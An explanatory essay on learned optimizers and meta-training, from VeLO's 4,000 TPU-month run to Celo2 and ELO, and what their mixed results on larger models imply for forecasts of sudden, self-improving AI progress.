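# The track record of learned optimizers and self-modifying networks as a forecasting signal

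## What two-level training is and why forecasters follow it

Two-level training is a family of machine-learning methods in which one optimization process adjusts how another learns. In ordinary training, a program tunes a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the network does some task well. Two-level training, also called bi-level optimization, adds a second, slower process. This process changes the learning rule, the network's design, or its starting weights, measures how well ordinary training then goes, and repeats. Researchers have tried versions of this since the 1990s.

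Forecasters follow these methods because it is unclear where progress in AI will come from. The dominant approach is to train a larger model on more data, using hand-written learning rules. That approach may continue, or automated search over learning methods may replace it. If it is replaced, it matters a great deal whether the change is gradual or sudden.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" supports both building bigger models and learning the rules that train them. As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarizes it, the lesson is that methods that scale with computation beat methods that rely on human expertise. This favors bigger models, but the rules that train those models are products of human expertise, so by the same reasoning learned rules should eventually outperform them. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasted a "manual" path to general AI with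 one on which an algorithm learns the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments, and thought the second might be faster.

Forecasters disagree widely about how suddenly AI could advance. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that a new kind of learning algorithm could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence with very little further research. A commenter on that essay objects that a weaker version would come first and that developers would combine it with existing language models, so the gains would blend into the older trend. Others reason from biological evolution, an outer process that built a much faster learner than itself, as Pope summarizes it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects machines to take over AI research from end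 to end, and in *Automating AI Research* (2026) he calls the future beyond that point "nearly-impossible-to-forecast".

Aggregate statistics don't settle much here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of how fast AI software improves could shift by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions, and that much of the measured gain may come from better data or from a few changes that matter more at large scale. The record of attempts to learn a learning method is narrower but more direct evidence.

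### Loss, gradient and optimizer

Training starts with a loss, a single number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on some data. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, then repeats, often many thousands of times:

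new w = w − α · g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if α is too small, and each step overshoots if it is too large.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the formula above is the simplest one. Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer, also keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale each weight's step separately. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes one influential design that takes in 39 numbers for each weight of the model, such as its gradient and several running averages, and has only 197 parameters of its own. The outer level of training sets those 197 parameters.

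### The two-level problem

Write φ for whatever the outer level controls, and w_t for the model's weights after t training steps. The problem is then:

choose φ to minimize F(φ) = the average over tasks of L(w_T)

where w_{t+1} = U_φ(w_t, g_t) for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

The second line is the inner loop, which is ordinary training for T steps with an update rule U_φ that computes the next weights from the current weights and gradient. The first line is the outer loop, which searches for the φ that minimizes the loss L after inner training.

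Textbook versions define the outer loss at the exact solution of the inner problem, as in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026). Nobody trains a large network that far, so practical versions stop after T steps. Each stretch of inner training that the outer loop scores is called an unroll. Moudgil and colleagues score the average loss over the whole unroll instead of the final loss, which rewards rules that make progress early. Running the outer loop is called meta-training. The standing concern is meta-generalization, which is whether a method tuned on one set of tasks still works on other tasks, larger models and longer runs.

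### One outer step by hand

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w and a loss of w², so the slope is 2w and the best weight is zero. The weight starts at 4, where the loss is 16, and φ is only the learning rate, set to 0.1. Each inner step multiplies w by 1 − 2φ = 0.8, so three steps take it from 4 to 3.2, then 2.56, then 2.048. The final loss is 4.19.

One turn of the outer loop adjusts the learning rate φ to reduce the final loss. The loss after three inner steps is 16(1 − 2φ)⁶, and its slope with respect to φ is −192(1 − 2φ)⁵, or −62.9 at φ = 0.1. The slope is negative, so a higher φ would lower the final loss. With an outer learning rate of 0.001, the outer step moves φ from 0.1 to 0.163, and three inner steps from w = 4 now end at a loss of 1.50. Further turns push φ towards 0.5, the value at which a single inner step lands exactly on zero.

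In real meta-training, φ may contain thousands of numbers, there is no simple formula for the final loss, and each evaluation of F requires running some training. The hard part is estimating the equivalent of that −62.9 well enough to use it.

### Where the outer signal comes from

The most direct way is to backpropagate through the unroll. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through a computation, and a training run is a long computation. In the toy case, raising φ during the first step moves w by −8 per unit of φ. The two later steps each shrink that effect to 0.8 of its size, so it changes the final w by −5.12. The second step's effect is −6.4, which shrinks once to −5.12, and the third step contributes −5.12 with no shrinkage. The sum is −15.36, and multiplying by the final slope of 4.096 gives −62.9.

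The backward pass needs the intermediate states of the training run, and a long run has many. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing them all would take terabytes even for a toy network that recognizes handwritten digits. The paper's method instead saves a few checkpoints and replays training from them whenever it needs a missing state. For a run of 1,024 steps, which the method repeatedly splits in half, it holds on the order of 20 states at a time but has to compute about 11 runs' worth of training steps. These memory and compute needs are low enough to make exact outer gradients practical for models with billions of weights.

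Even exact gradients can be useless. The ones that Engstrom and colleagues computed for standard training routines were often infinite, and the researchers had to redesign the routines to get useful gradients. The toy model helps show why. With a learning rate φ of 1.1, each step multiplies w by −1.2, so the effect of a small change grows with every step. The outer slope is about 478 after 3 steps, about 20,000 after 10, and about 220 billion after 50. At φ = 0.1 the effect shrinks instead, and the slope after 50 steps is less than a millionth. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) derives the general version. The outer gradient contains a product with one matrix for each training step, and that product can grow exponentially with the length of the unroll.

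With real networks, the gradient can be misleading as well as large. In the same paper, the researchers trained a small network for 40 steps with Adam, at learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began close together and ended in drastically different networks. A final loss like that is jagged when plotted against φ, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the overall trend. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, identify this as chaos, the butterfly effect known from weather. *PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning control policies, reports that the gradient's variance explodes along with its size, so a single sample carries essentially no information. Capping the gradient's size, a common remedy, does not make its direction any less random.

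Even well-behaved problems have a milder form of this. Mehmood and colleagues study inner training that converges steadily, where each step multiplies the error by at most ρ, a number below 1. Their bound on the error in the derivative after k steps contains a term proportional to k·ρ^(k−1), which rises until about step 10 for ρ = 0.9, or about step 100 for ρ = 0.99, and then falls. So on a plain quadratic, a somewhat longer unroll can give a worse outer signal than a shorter one. To fix this, they leave the earliest steps out of the derivative.

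Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. The method adds a small random perturbation ε to φ, trains, and records the loss, then does the same with the perturbation reversed. In the toy case φ = 0.11 gives a final loss of 3.60 and φ = 0.09 gives 4.86. Dividing the difference by 0.02 yields −63.0, very near the exact answer, with no differentiation through the run. Real meta-training averages over many random pairs:

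estimate = (1/2σ²) · average of ε · [F(φ + ε) − F(φ − ε)]

where σ is the typical size of a perturbation. The averaging blurs the jagged landscape, so the estimate follows its broad shape. Metz and colleagues measured the difference in 2018. Early in meta-training, their backpropagated estimate had about five orders of magnitude less variance than the one from evolution strategies, and by the end it had about twenty orders of magnitude more. The price is compute. Each estimate takes many complete inner runs, φ changes only once per batch of them, and the estimates get worse as φ gains entries.

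An obvious way to reduce computation is to truncate the inner loop, running it for K steps, with K much smaller than T, then updating φ and continuing from there. Backpropagation and evolution strategies can both be used this way, but both then give a biased signal because they ignore effects that appear after the K steps. In the three-step toy example, backpropagating through only the last step gives a slope of −21.0 instead of −62.9. The sign is still correct in that case, but truncation can reverse it. In one experiment from the 2018 paper, Adam started close to its best learning rate, and training with short truncation windows lowered the rate and raised the loss.

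*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), which removes the bias while keeping the windows short. PES runs many copies of the inner training side by side. After each window, a copy keeps its weights and draws a new perturbation of φ. PES then multiplies the loss in the new window by the sum of all the perturbations that copy has received, whereas ordinary truncation would use only the latest. Loss in the fifth window therefore counts as evidence about the perturbations in windows one to five, which is correct because all five shaped the weights. For a learned optimizer, Vicol and colleagues used windows of 4 steps in a run of 1,000, which allows φ to change 250 times per run instead of once.

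PES has its own drawbacks. The accumulated sums get noisier as the number of windows rises, and the weights carried forward were partly produced by older values of φ. Long runs also remain difficult. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), which still relies on PES, notes that a learned optimizer's errors compound, so training is most likely to diverge late in a long unroll.

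### The single-run baseline

A learned optimizer may beat Adam on the same model, but that comparison leaves out the compute used for meta-training. The usual defense is amortization, the idea that meta-training happens once and saves more compute than it used over many later training runs. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) points out that those later runs have to be on new tasks, because meta-training has already found good solutions to the old ones. The savings therefore depend on meta-generalization, meaning how well the optimizer works on tasks it was not meta-trained on.

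A stricter standard is the single-run baseline, which is the result of training one large model with a good hand-designed method and as much compute as the learned method used in total, including meta-training. This is the fair test for a forecast because a developer with a fixed compute budget faces the same choice. Compute used in the outer loop can't be used for a bigger model or a longer run, so if meta-training takes a fifth of the budget, the learned method must be 1.25 times as efficient as the hand-designed one to match the single run.

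The baseline has to be both strong and large. Rezk and colleagues complain that unfair comparisons are common in optimizer research, for instance when one method gets more tuning than another. Size matters because an algorithm's advantage can change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that is equivalent to having twice the compute at around 10¹⁵ training operations and a thousand times the compute at 10²⁵. An advantage could also fade with scale, so a win or a loss on a small model is weak evidence by itself.

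### What the outer loop can change

The formula leaves φ open, and researchers have chosen very different things for it to represent. The most literal choice is the update rule, as in the learned optimizers VeLO and Celo2. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) instead learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. Large language models arguably achieve something similar without an explicit outer loop through in-context learning, in which they pick up a task from examples in the input while their stored weights stay fixed. Neural architecture search varies the network's design. DiscoRL varies the targets an agent learns towards, which produces a new rule for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In the remaining cases, the two levels are less distinct because the model helps change its own weights. Hope, a self-modifying network, computes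 changes to some of its weights while it runs, and SEAL trains a language model to write the data for its own further training.

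## VeLO: a learned optimizer trained with 4,000 TPU-months of compute

The current line of learned optimizers began with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), in which Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues replaced the hand-written update rule with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next. One small LSTM updated every weight of the model and kept a separate memory for each. The researchers trained it on runs of 100 steps, and on new problems of the same kind it beat Adam and three other standard optimizers, all with tuned learning rates. It still won when they doubled the width of the small digit-recognition network it was training or added a second layer, but it failed when they changed the network's activation function, the formula that shapes each unit's output. Lv, Jiang and Li pointed out in *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017)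 that the optimizer did well for 200 steps but that the loss rose dramatically on much longer runs. Both are failures of meta-generalization, and an obvious remedy was to meta-train on a far wider range of tasks.

VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", is the largest test of that remedy. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it with about a thousand times as many tasks and a hundred times as much compute as in their own earlier work. Training took roughly 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month.

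### How VeLO computes an update

A learned optimizer has to use little compute, because it runs once for every weight at every training step. If it is slow, Adam can take more steps in the same time. But Metz and colleagues found that the very small networks that had worked well as optimizers for single tasks lacked the capacity to do well on many tasks.

VeLO splits the work between two networks. The larger one is an LSTM with 512 units, which runs once per tensor (a block of weights, such as the matrix of one layer). The smaller one has two hidden layers of four units each and runs for every weight. At each training step, the LSTM outputs mixing coefficients for each tensor, which VeLO uses to blend a bank of weight sets, all learned in meta-training, into one small network for that tensor. Each tensor therefore gets its own update rule, which can change during the run. The LSTM adds little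 computation because a large model has far fewer tensors than weights.

The LSTM's inputs describe the state of the run: how much of it is over, whether the loss has been rising or falling on ten different timescales, and summary statistics of the tensor's gradients. It also receives a signal pooled from all the other tensors. The small network works with information about its own weight, including running averages of the gradient over three timescales and of the squared gradient, much like those that Adam keeps. The change to the weight is then

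Δw = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · c) · ‖w‖

where d is the small network's output, c is a number from the LSTM that acts as the tensor's learning rate, and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the tensor's weights. The user has no learning rate to choose. The only setting is the total number of training steps, which VeLO needs in order to compute how much of the run is left.

VeLO's update takes about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent, but the optimizer normally accounts for a small part of the time it takes to train a large model. For PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights spread over thousands of chips, Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would need 0.3 seconds of a 17.6-second training step, or about 2% extra. In their experiments, the overhead ranged from minimal to twice the training time, mostly because of inefficient implementations. VeLO also needs about twice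 as much memory as Adam.

### Four weeks of meta-training

The team wrote a program to generate training tasks because no ready-made collection had the thousands they needed. The program picks a type of model, such as an image classifier, a small language model or an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it). It then picks the dataset and details such as width and depth at random. One task might be to train a classifier with three hidden layers of 60 units on images 16 pixels across. To vary the tasks further, the program randomly alters some of them by rescaling the weights by factors of up to 1,000, delivering each gradient up to eight steps late, or using lower numerical precision.

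These tasks are tiny by modern AI standards, which limited the compute needed for meta-training. Run times still varied by up to four orders of magnitude, so the team trained another network to predict a task's run time from its description and used the predictions to sample mostly fast tasks.

Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO using evolution strategies with full-length unrolls, accepting the extra compute for the sake of simplicity, and scored each run only on its final training loss. Because meta-training didn't reward early progress, the loss under VeLO can level off or even rise mid-run, then drop steeply just before the end.

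Losses on different tasks also have different scales, so the team rescaled the outer gradient from every task to the same length before averaging. This kept any one task from dominating, but the averaged gradient is no longer the gradient of any well-defined objective.

Meta-training followed a curriculum that began with small tasks and short runs. The first phase lasted 17 days, and each outer update used 131,072 tasks. The team then moved to mid-sized tasks because VeLO had started to overfit to the small ones. When evaluation runs began to diverge, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the number of tasks per update. Finally, they raised the maximum run length from 20,000 steps to 200,000 because VeLO was doing badly on long runs.

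Training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators, most of them otherwise idle chips in Google data centers around the world. The chips' matrix units ran at less than 10% of capacity because they were designed for large computations, while VeLO's training used small, repetitive ones. Metz and colleagues were able to do only one full-scale run, and they describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate. VeLO is therefore the only example of a learned optimizer trained at this scale, and a second attempt with different choices might have gone noticeably better or worse.

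VeLO learned some strategies that nobody had programmed. Its step sizes grow at the start of a run and shrink at the end, as in hand-written schedules. They also grow slowly through the first half of training, which the researchers had not seen in any hand-designed method. Step sizes can differ by a factor of a million between tensors of the same model.

### Speedups on 83 small tasks

The main evidence for VeLO comes from VeLOdrome, a suite of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on a single chip. The team ran VeLO for 10,000 steps on each task and counted how many steps Adam would need to reach the same loss, using the best of a range of learning rates. Adam needed more steps on all 83 tasks, including over 4 times as many on about half of them and over 16 times as many on 14%. A single VeLO run also beat a 1,000-trial search over the settings of NAdamW, a close relative of Adam, on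 more than 85% of the tasks.

Part of these large gains comes from the choice of baseline. The comparison kept Adam's learning rate constant, whereas practitioners usually lower it during training, as VeLO had learned to do. In an appendix, Metz and colleagues add 26 less conventional tasks and repeat the comparison against a stronger baseline, the best of four methods that include two versions of Adam with a falling learning rate. The table gives the appendix's summary figures, which appear to cover all 109 tasks. Each figure is the number of steps the baseline needs divided by the number the optimizer took, so a value below 1 means the optimizer did worse than the baseline.

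| Optimizer | Baseline | 5th percentile of tasks | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO, one run | Adam, constant rate | 0.03 | 3.25 | 7.21 |
| VeLO, one run | Best of four methods | 0.02 | 2.18 | 3.87 |
| NAdamW, best of 1,000 runs | Adam, constant rate | 1.47 | 2.70 | 8.66 |
| NAdamW, best of 1,000 runs | Best of four methods | 1.07 | 1.75 | 2.94 |

VeLO typically has about a twofold advantage over the stronger baseline, which is still remarkable for a method with no tuning. But VeLO fails badly at the 5th percentile, where the baseline reached VeLO's final loss in 2% of the steps. The heavily tuned NAdamW has no such tail of bad failures. All of these figures count steps, not seconds, so they leave out the extra time VeLO takes per step.

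The team also tested VeLO on six larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of them, measured by training loss. On the sixth, a network that predicts properties of molecules, it did about as well as a middling Adam run. When the researchers gave Adam 100 runs instead of 20, VeLO fell behind on a translation task where it had previously won. On validation data, which the model does not train on, VeLO was clearly better than Adam on two workloads, about equal on two, and much worse on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

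### Failures on larger models and longer runs

The failures Metz and colleagues report for VeLO all occur on tasks very unlike those in its meta-training. The most important failure for forecasting is that VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million weights. Only a few meta-training tasks had involved models even 5% that large. A language model with 100 million weights diverged on many runs until the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gave VeLO a setting to tune after all. A model with 8 billion weights was unstable even with weight decay, and it did worse per step than the same model trained with an untuned hand-designed optimizer, although VeLO had four times as much data per step. In 2026 tests, VeLO again failed on billion-weight language models.

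In tests on smaller models, VeLO's advantage over tuned Adam did not grow with model size. The team trained three kinds of network at many different widths, for 10,000 steps each. With Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, VeLO's lead was roughly constant across sizes. A Transformer with 10 million weights reached a lower loss under VeLO than one with 100 million did under tuned Adam. With autoencoders and image classifiers, Adam caught up as the models grew.

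Long runs were another weakness, despite the final phase of meta-training. In predicting the energies of crystals, VeLO did better in 46,000 steps than the baseline did in 184,000, and it stayed well ahead in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

VeLO also performs poorly when it takes over a partly trained model. The loss jumps when it continues a run that Adam started, because every meta-training run began from random weights. This is a practical limitation because developers routinely train existing models further. Its results in reinforcement learning were weak too. In one setup VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, though Adam with default settings did better. In another, the robot only learned to stand still.

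The team spent about five days on 16 accelerators meta-training VeLO further on one small Transformer, which raised its speedup over Adam on that model from 3.2 times to 4.2 times. The benefit carried over to a model four times as wide but was much smaller there, with the tuned version improving performance by about 10%.

### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

Training a learned optimizer is an optimization problem, and the outer loop normally uses Adam. If VeLO worked better than Adam here, it could help produce a better VeLO, which might then produce a better one still. The team had this in mind from the start and included small learned-optimizer training tasks in the meta-training mix. Their appendix reports the results of using VeLO this way.

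The first experiments used learned optimizers that only had to handle a single image-classification task. With outer gradients estimated by evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three setups and diverged in the third. With backpropagated gradients, it matched or beat Adam every time, but training was considerably less stable.

The next test used VeLO to train other optimizers for a mixture of four small image datasets. VeLO did as well as tuned Adam when training a simple design with one small network per weight, but training diverged when the optimizer had VeLO's own two-network design. Using four times as many tasks per update made training much more stable, but VeLO still lagged behind Adam.

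The team repeated VeLO's full meta-training setup on about 4,000 machines, with VeLO in Adam's place. Training quickly diverged. VeLO did make continual progress in training an older learned optimizer with a different design, which the researchers call promising. Overall, though, they conclude that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach". They could not run careful experiments at the largest scale, so a fairly small change might have prevented the divergence.

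This is a direct test of recursive self-improvement in a narrow domain, and the process failed at the first iteration. Even a success would not by itself have made gains compound. If VeLO had trained its successor in half the usual number of outer updates, the compute required would have fallen from 4,000 TPU-months to about 2,000. For the third generation to need even less, the second would have to be better than the first at training optimizers in particular, and this was one of the kinds of task on which VeLO was weakest.

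### The independent test

Rezk and colleagues retested VeLO in 2023 on four MLCommons workloads against hand-designed optimizers that they left untuned. This should have favored VeLO, whose main selling point is that it needs no tuning while its rivals do. But VeLO did not consistently reach a better loss, and it was no faster at reducing the training loss. It came out best on one measure, wall-clock time on validation data.

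Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune. The user has to state the number of training steps in advance, as hand-written schedules often require too, and they found that the results were sensitive to that number. The right number depends on the problem, and finding it can take several runs, which VeLO was supposed to make unnecessary.

The original evaluation covered many more tasks, but they were more favorable to VeLO. VeLOdrome's tasks resemble those used in meta-training but are more neatly specified. The team had also built up its task collection gradually to judge its own optimizers. During meta-training, they monitored VeLO's results on some of the evaluation tasks and changed their approach when those results looked bad. VeLO never trained on these tasks directly, but its designers made choices that suited them, so the suite is not a clean test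 of how VeLO would perform on problems chosen by someone else.

The retest avoids this problem but covers only four workloads, so a single bad result can change the ranking, and an optimizer's default settings may suit one workload by luck. The retest is good evidence against the claim that VeLO is a dependable replacement for Adam, but four workloads are too few to estimate reliably how often VeLO would lose.

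The two evaluations also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The original paper's validation results on the MLCommons workloads were already mixed. The fourfold speedups come from small tasks similar to those in meta-training, and on larger, more realistic tasks both teams found VeLO closer to parity with the optimizers it was compared against. The larger tasks are more informative for forecasting because the training runs that advance AI are larger still. Neither set of comparisons includes the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO, and parity is a poor result once that compute is counted.

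### AlgoPerf

MLCommons also runs AlgoPerf, a public contest that would suit a learned optimizer well. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organizers measure how long it takes to train a set of models to a fixed level of performance on identical hardware. The "self-tuning" track matches the use VeLO was designed for, because an entry must either use the same settings for every model or do its tuning during the timed run.

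Hand-designed methods have won so far. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW without a learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning track. It was about 8% faster than the organizers' baseline, which no other entry in that track beat. In the other track, which allows some tuning for each model, the winner was about 28% faster than a separate baseline.

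*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an updated self-tuning track with nine workloads, one of them a language model. None of the 13 entries is a learned optimizer. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, although it reached the target on only six of the nine workloads. An entry whose settings made it equivalent to well-tuned AdamW came second.

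In the first competition, specialists' best new methods beat a strong baseline by roughly 8% to 28% when scored on elapsed time. A learned optimizer that kept even a modest part of VeLO's reported fourfold speedup under these conditions would have won easily.

The absence of a learned optimizer from the 2026 list is weaker evidence than a defeat would be, since somebody has to do the work of entering one. Janson, Thérien and colleagues, who built a library of learned optimizers for PyTorch, say that VeLO has remained largely inaccessible to most practitioners, partly because it depends on JAX, a less common framework. Dependence on JAX can't fully explain the absence, because AlgoPerf accepts JAX entries and several of the 13 used it. The compute needed for training has probably held the field back more. *Celo*, a later attempt to train versatile optimizers with much less compute, starts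 from the premise that VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months make further improvement by the same method impractical.

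## Celo2 and ELO: learned optimizers trained in a few GPU-hours

VeLO's failures on large models could mean that 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training was too little, or that its outer loop had learned rules that hold only for small networks and short runs. University groups could not afford more meta-training, so they looked for designs that transfer better. By 2026 they had optimizers that need only a few GPU-hours of meta-training and still work on a language model with more than a billion weights. They made much of that progress by reducing what the outer loop has to learn.

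### μLO and Celo

VeLO performs poorly on models much wider than those in its meta-training, partly because its updates can be too strong for wide layers. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from every unit in the layer before it, so if an optimizer moves all the incoming weights by similar amounts, the effect on the unit grows with the number of inputs. An update that suits a layer of 128 units can therefore be 64 times too strong in a layer of 8,192.

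In *Train Small, Generalize Large*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) corrected for this with μP, a set of scaling rules that researchers already used to carry Adam's settings from small networks to large ones. The main rule divides each hidden layer's update by its number of inputs. The team meta-trained the resulting optimizer, μLO, for 100 GPU-hours on image classifiers up to 1,024 units wide, in runs of 1,000 steps. μLO then trained classifiers up to 8,192 units wide, while learned optimizers without the scaling rules mostly diverged or stalled. The optimizer also stayed stable in networks about five times as deep and runs 25 times as long, which the theory behind μP does not predict.

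μLO ranked ahead of AdamW on the widest networks, but the researchers had tuned AdamW at a width of 1,024, so its settings may not have suited them. It did badly on larger jobs. Janson, Thérien and colleagues, in *PyLO* (2026), trained an image classifier for 150,000 steps and found that μLO diverged after 65,000. On a language model with 355 million weights, μLO finished with a loss of 3.18, against 2.91 for Adam and 2.89 for VeLO. A hand-written schedule that lowered the step size over time let μLO complete the image run and raised its best accuracy from 62% to 71%, still short of Adam's 77%.

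*Celo* also separates the step size from the rest of the update. A small network computes each weight's update, and an LSTM sets one step-size multiplier for the whole model. The researchers meta-trained the update network first, froze it, and then trained the LSTM. They used four datasets of images shrunk to 8×8 pixels and a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units. To add variety to so few tasks, they randomly rescaled the weights, a form of task augmentation that VeLO's designers had also used.

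Meta-training Celo took 24 GPU-hours. On 17 small test tasks, Celo typically needed a little over half as many steps as the best tuned Adam run to reach the same loss. Adam's final loss was typically 1.2 times Celo's. That ratio fell to 0.99 without the learned schedule, and to 0.89 when the researchers trained both parts together. But Celo did not transfer to large models, and its developers later blamed the learned schedule.

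### How Celo2 works

In February 2026 Moudgil and colleagues released Celo2, which leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. Its learned part is a network with two hidden layers of eight units, which runs once for every weight. The inputs are much the same as VeLO's, but the only output is a direction u. For each weight matrix W, the full update is:

u = network(inputs)

v = orthogonalize(u)

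new W = W − η · v / rms(v) − η · λ · W

Here η is the learning rate the user picks, rms(v) is the typical size of the entries in v, and λ sets the weight decay. Dividing by rms(v) gives every update the same overall size before the learning rate applies, so unfamiliar gradients can't produce an oversized step, as could happen in earlier designs that used the network's raw output. Biases and embeddings get ordinary AdamW updates.

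The orthogonalization step comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradients. A few strong patterns usually dominate this average. Muon uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to replace it with a nearly orthogonal matrix, which keeps the patterns but gives them all about the same strength.

Celo2's meta-training used the same four 8×8 image tasks as Celo. Unrolls lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and a truncated estimator (PES) allowed an outer update every 50 steps. Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU. VeLO's took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. That is about 650,000 times Celo2's total, although the chips are not directly comparable.

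In the largest test, Celo2 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. It remained stable and finished with a lower loss than both tuned AdamW and VeLO. Celo2 also beat AdamW on an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest unroll in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It roughly matched AdamW at training agents to play Atari games, where VeLO stalled.

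The AdamW baseline may have been a little weak. Moudgil and colleagues ran it with a decay setting of 0.999 for its running average of squared gradients, though they describe 0.95 as standard in recent language-model work. A simplified version of Celo2 did noticeably worse at 0.999 than at 0.95. AdamW may respond differently, but a better setting could have narrowed the gap.

Meta-training Celo2 takes so little compute that amortizing it over many runs hardly matters. Training the 1.3-billion-weight model once takes far more, and even a thousand rounds of meta-training to search for a better design would take only 4,500 GPU-hours. A developer comparing Celo2 with the single-run baseline can almost ignore the outer loop's compute and ask whether Celo2 beats the best hand-designed optimizer at the scale of the planned run.

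### How much of Celo2 is learned

Celo2-base, the simplified version, drops orthogonalization and applies the learned rule to every weight, including biases. It trains a language model with 124 million weights without instability, so the learned rule works by itself, but the hand-designed parts improve it. Adding orthogonalization after meta-training lowered the loss, and including it during meta-training lowered the loss further. Using AdamW for the biases and other one-dimensional weights improved results further.

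Moudgil and colleagues also varied Celo2-base itself and tested each version on a language model with 30 million weights:

| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| Running average of squared gradients set to 0.999 | 3.893 |
| Network also outputs a step size for each weight | 3.900 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| Four hidden units per layer, as in VeLO | 4.128 |
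| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

People made all of these choices, and the table compares them by results on text. The outer loop used only tiny images, but the researchers tested designs on a language model when searching for a good one, so the transfer to language is somewhat less surprising than it first appears.

A comparison with Muon on the 124-million-weight model isolates the outer loop's contribution, because the version of Celo2 tested differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the learned network's output instead of a plain running average of gradients. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its final loss was 3.35588 against Muon's 3.35636, a difference that could easily be noise.

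The default Celo2, without the 0.2 update multiplier that the researchers borrowed from a variant of Muon, ended at a loss of 3.36785. Adding that constant therefore changed the loss about 25 times as much as replacing Muon's running average with a learned network did. This evidence suggests that Celo2's advantage over AdamW comes mostly from the parts it shares with Muon. The learned network might contribute more if its meta-training included language tasks, which Moudgil and colleagues leave to future work.

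### ELO: longer runs and a hand-designed teacher

Celo2's longest unrolls are 2,000 steps, while even a modest language-model run takes about 19,000. Later in 2026, Huang and colleagues addressed this gap with ELO, a meta-training procedure that works with existing optimizer designs. Meta-training normally starts every unroll from random weights, so it keeps using compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well, and uses much less on the late steps, where training tends to diverge.

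ELO's remedy is a resume buffer, which saves the inner training state from the lowest-loss step of each unroll, because progress stalled or reversed after that step. The next unroll starts from this saved state with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from random weights, so short unrolls join into longer runs of about five unrolls on average. At a probability of 0.9, the longest inner run reached step 91,221, compared with step 5,153 at 0.1.

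The buffer alone made meta-training unstable, since a barely trained optimizer produces wild results late in a run. ELO therefore begins by imitating an "expert", a hand-designed optimizer, and gradually phases the imitation out. A number α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training, and the outer loss is:

outer loss = (1 − α) · imitation loss + α · task loss

The imitation loss measures how far the learned update differs from the expert's, with a weight of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on size. The inner network's weights follow the same blend, moving at first by the expert's update and at the end entirely by the learned one. By then only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can in principle surpass the expert. Muon was the best expert for Celo2's design, and Adam was the best for a simpler design without orthogonalization. Meta-training Celo2 took 6 hours and 25 minutes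 on one H100 GPU with ELO, compared with 5 hours and 11 minutes without it.

ELO clearly improves meta-training. It raised the simpler design's accuracy on a standard image-classification task with a vision Transformer from 32% to 75%, slightly above AdamW's 74%. On ResNet-50, the same optimizer scored 74%, below AdamW's 76%. So without Muon's orthogonalization, the learned rule roughly matched AdamW. Celo2 trained with ELO beat AdamW on both networks, but Huang and colleagues did not run Muon on them, so orthogonalization may explain some of that lead.

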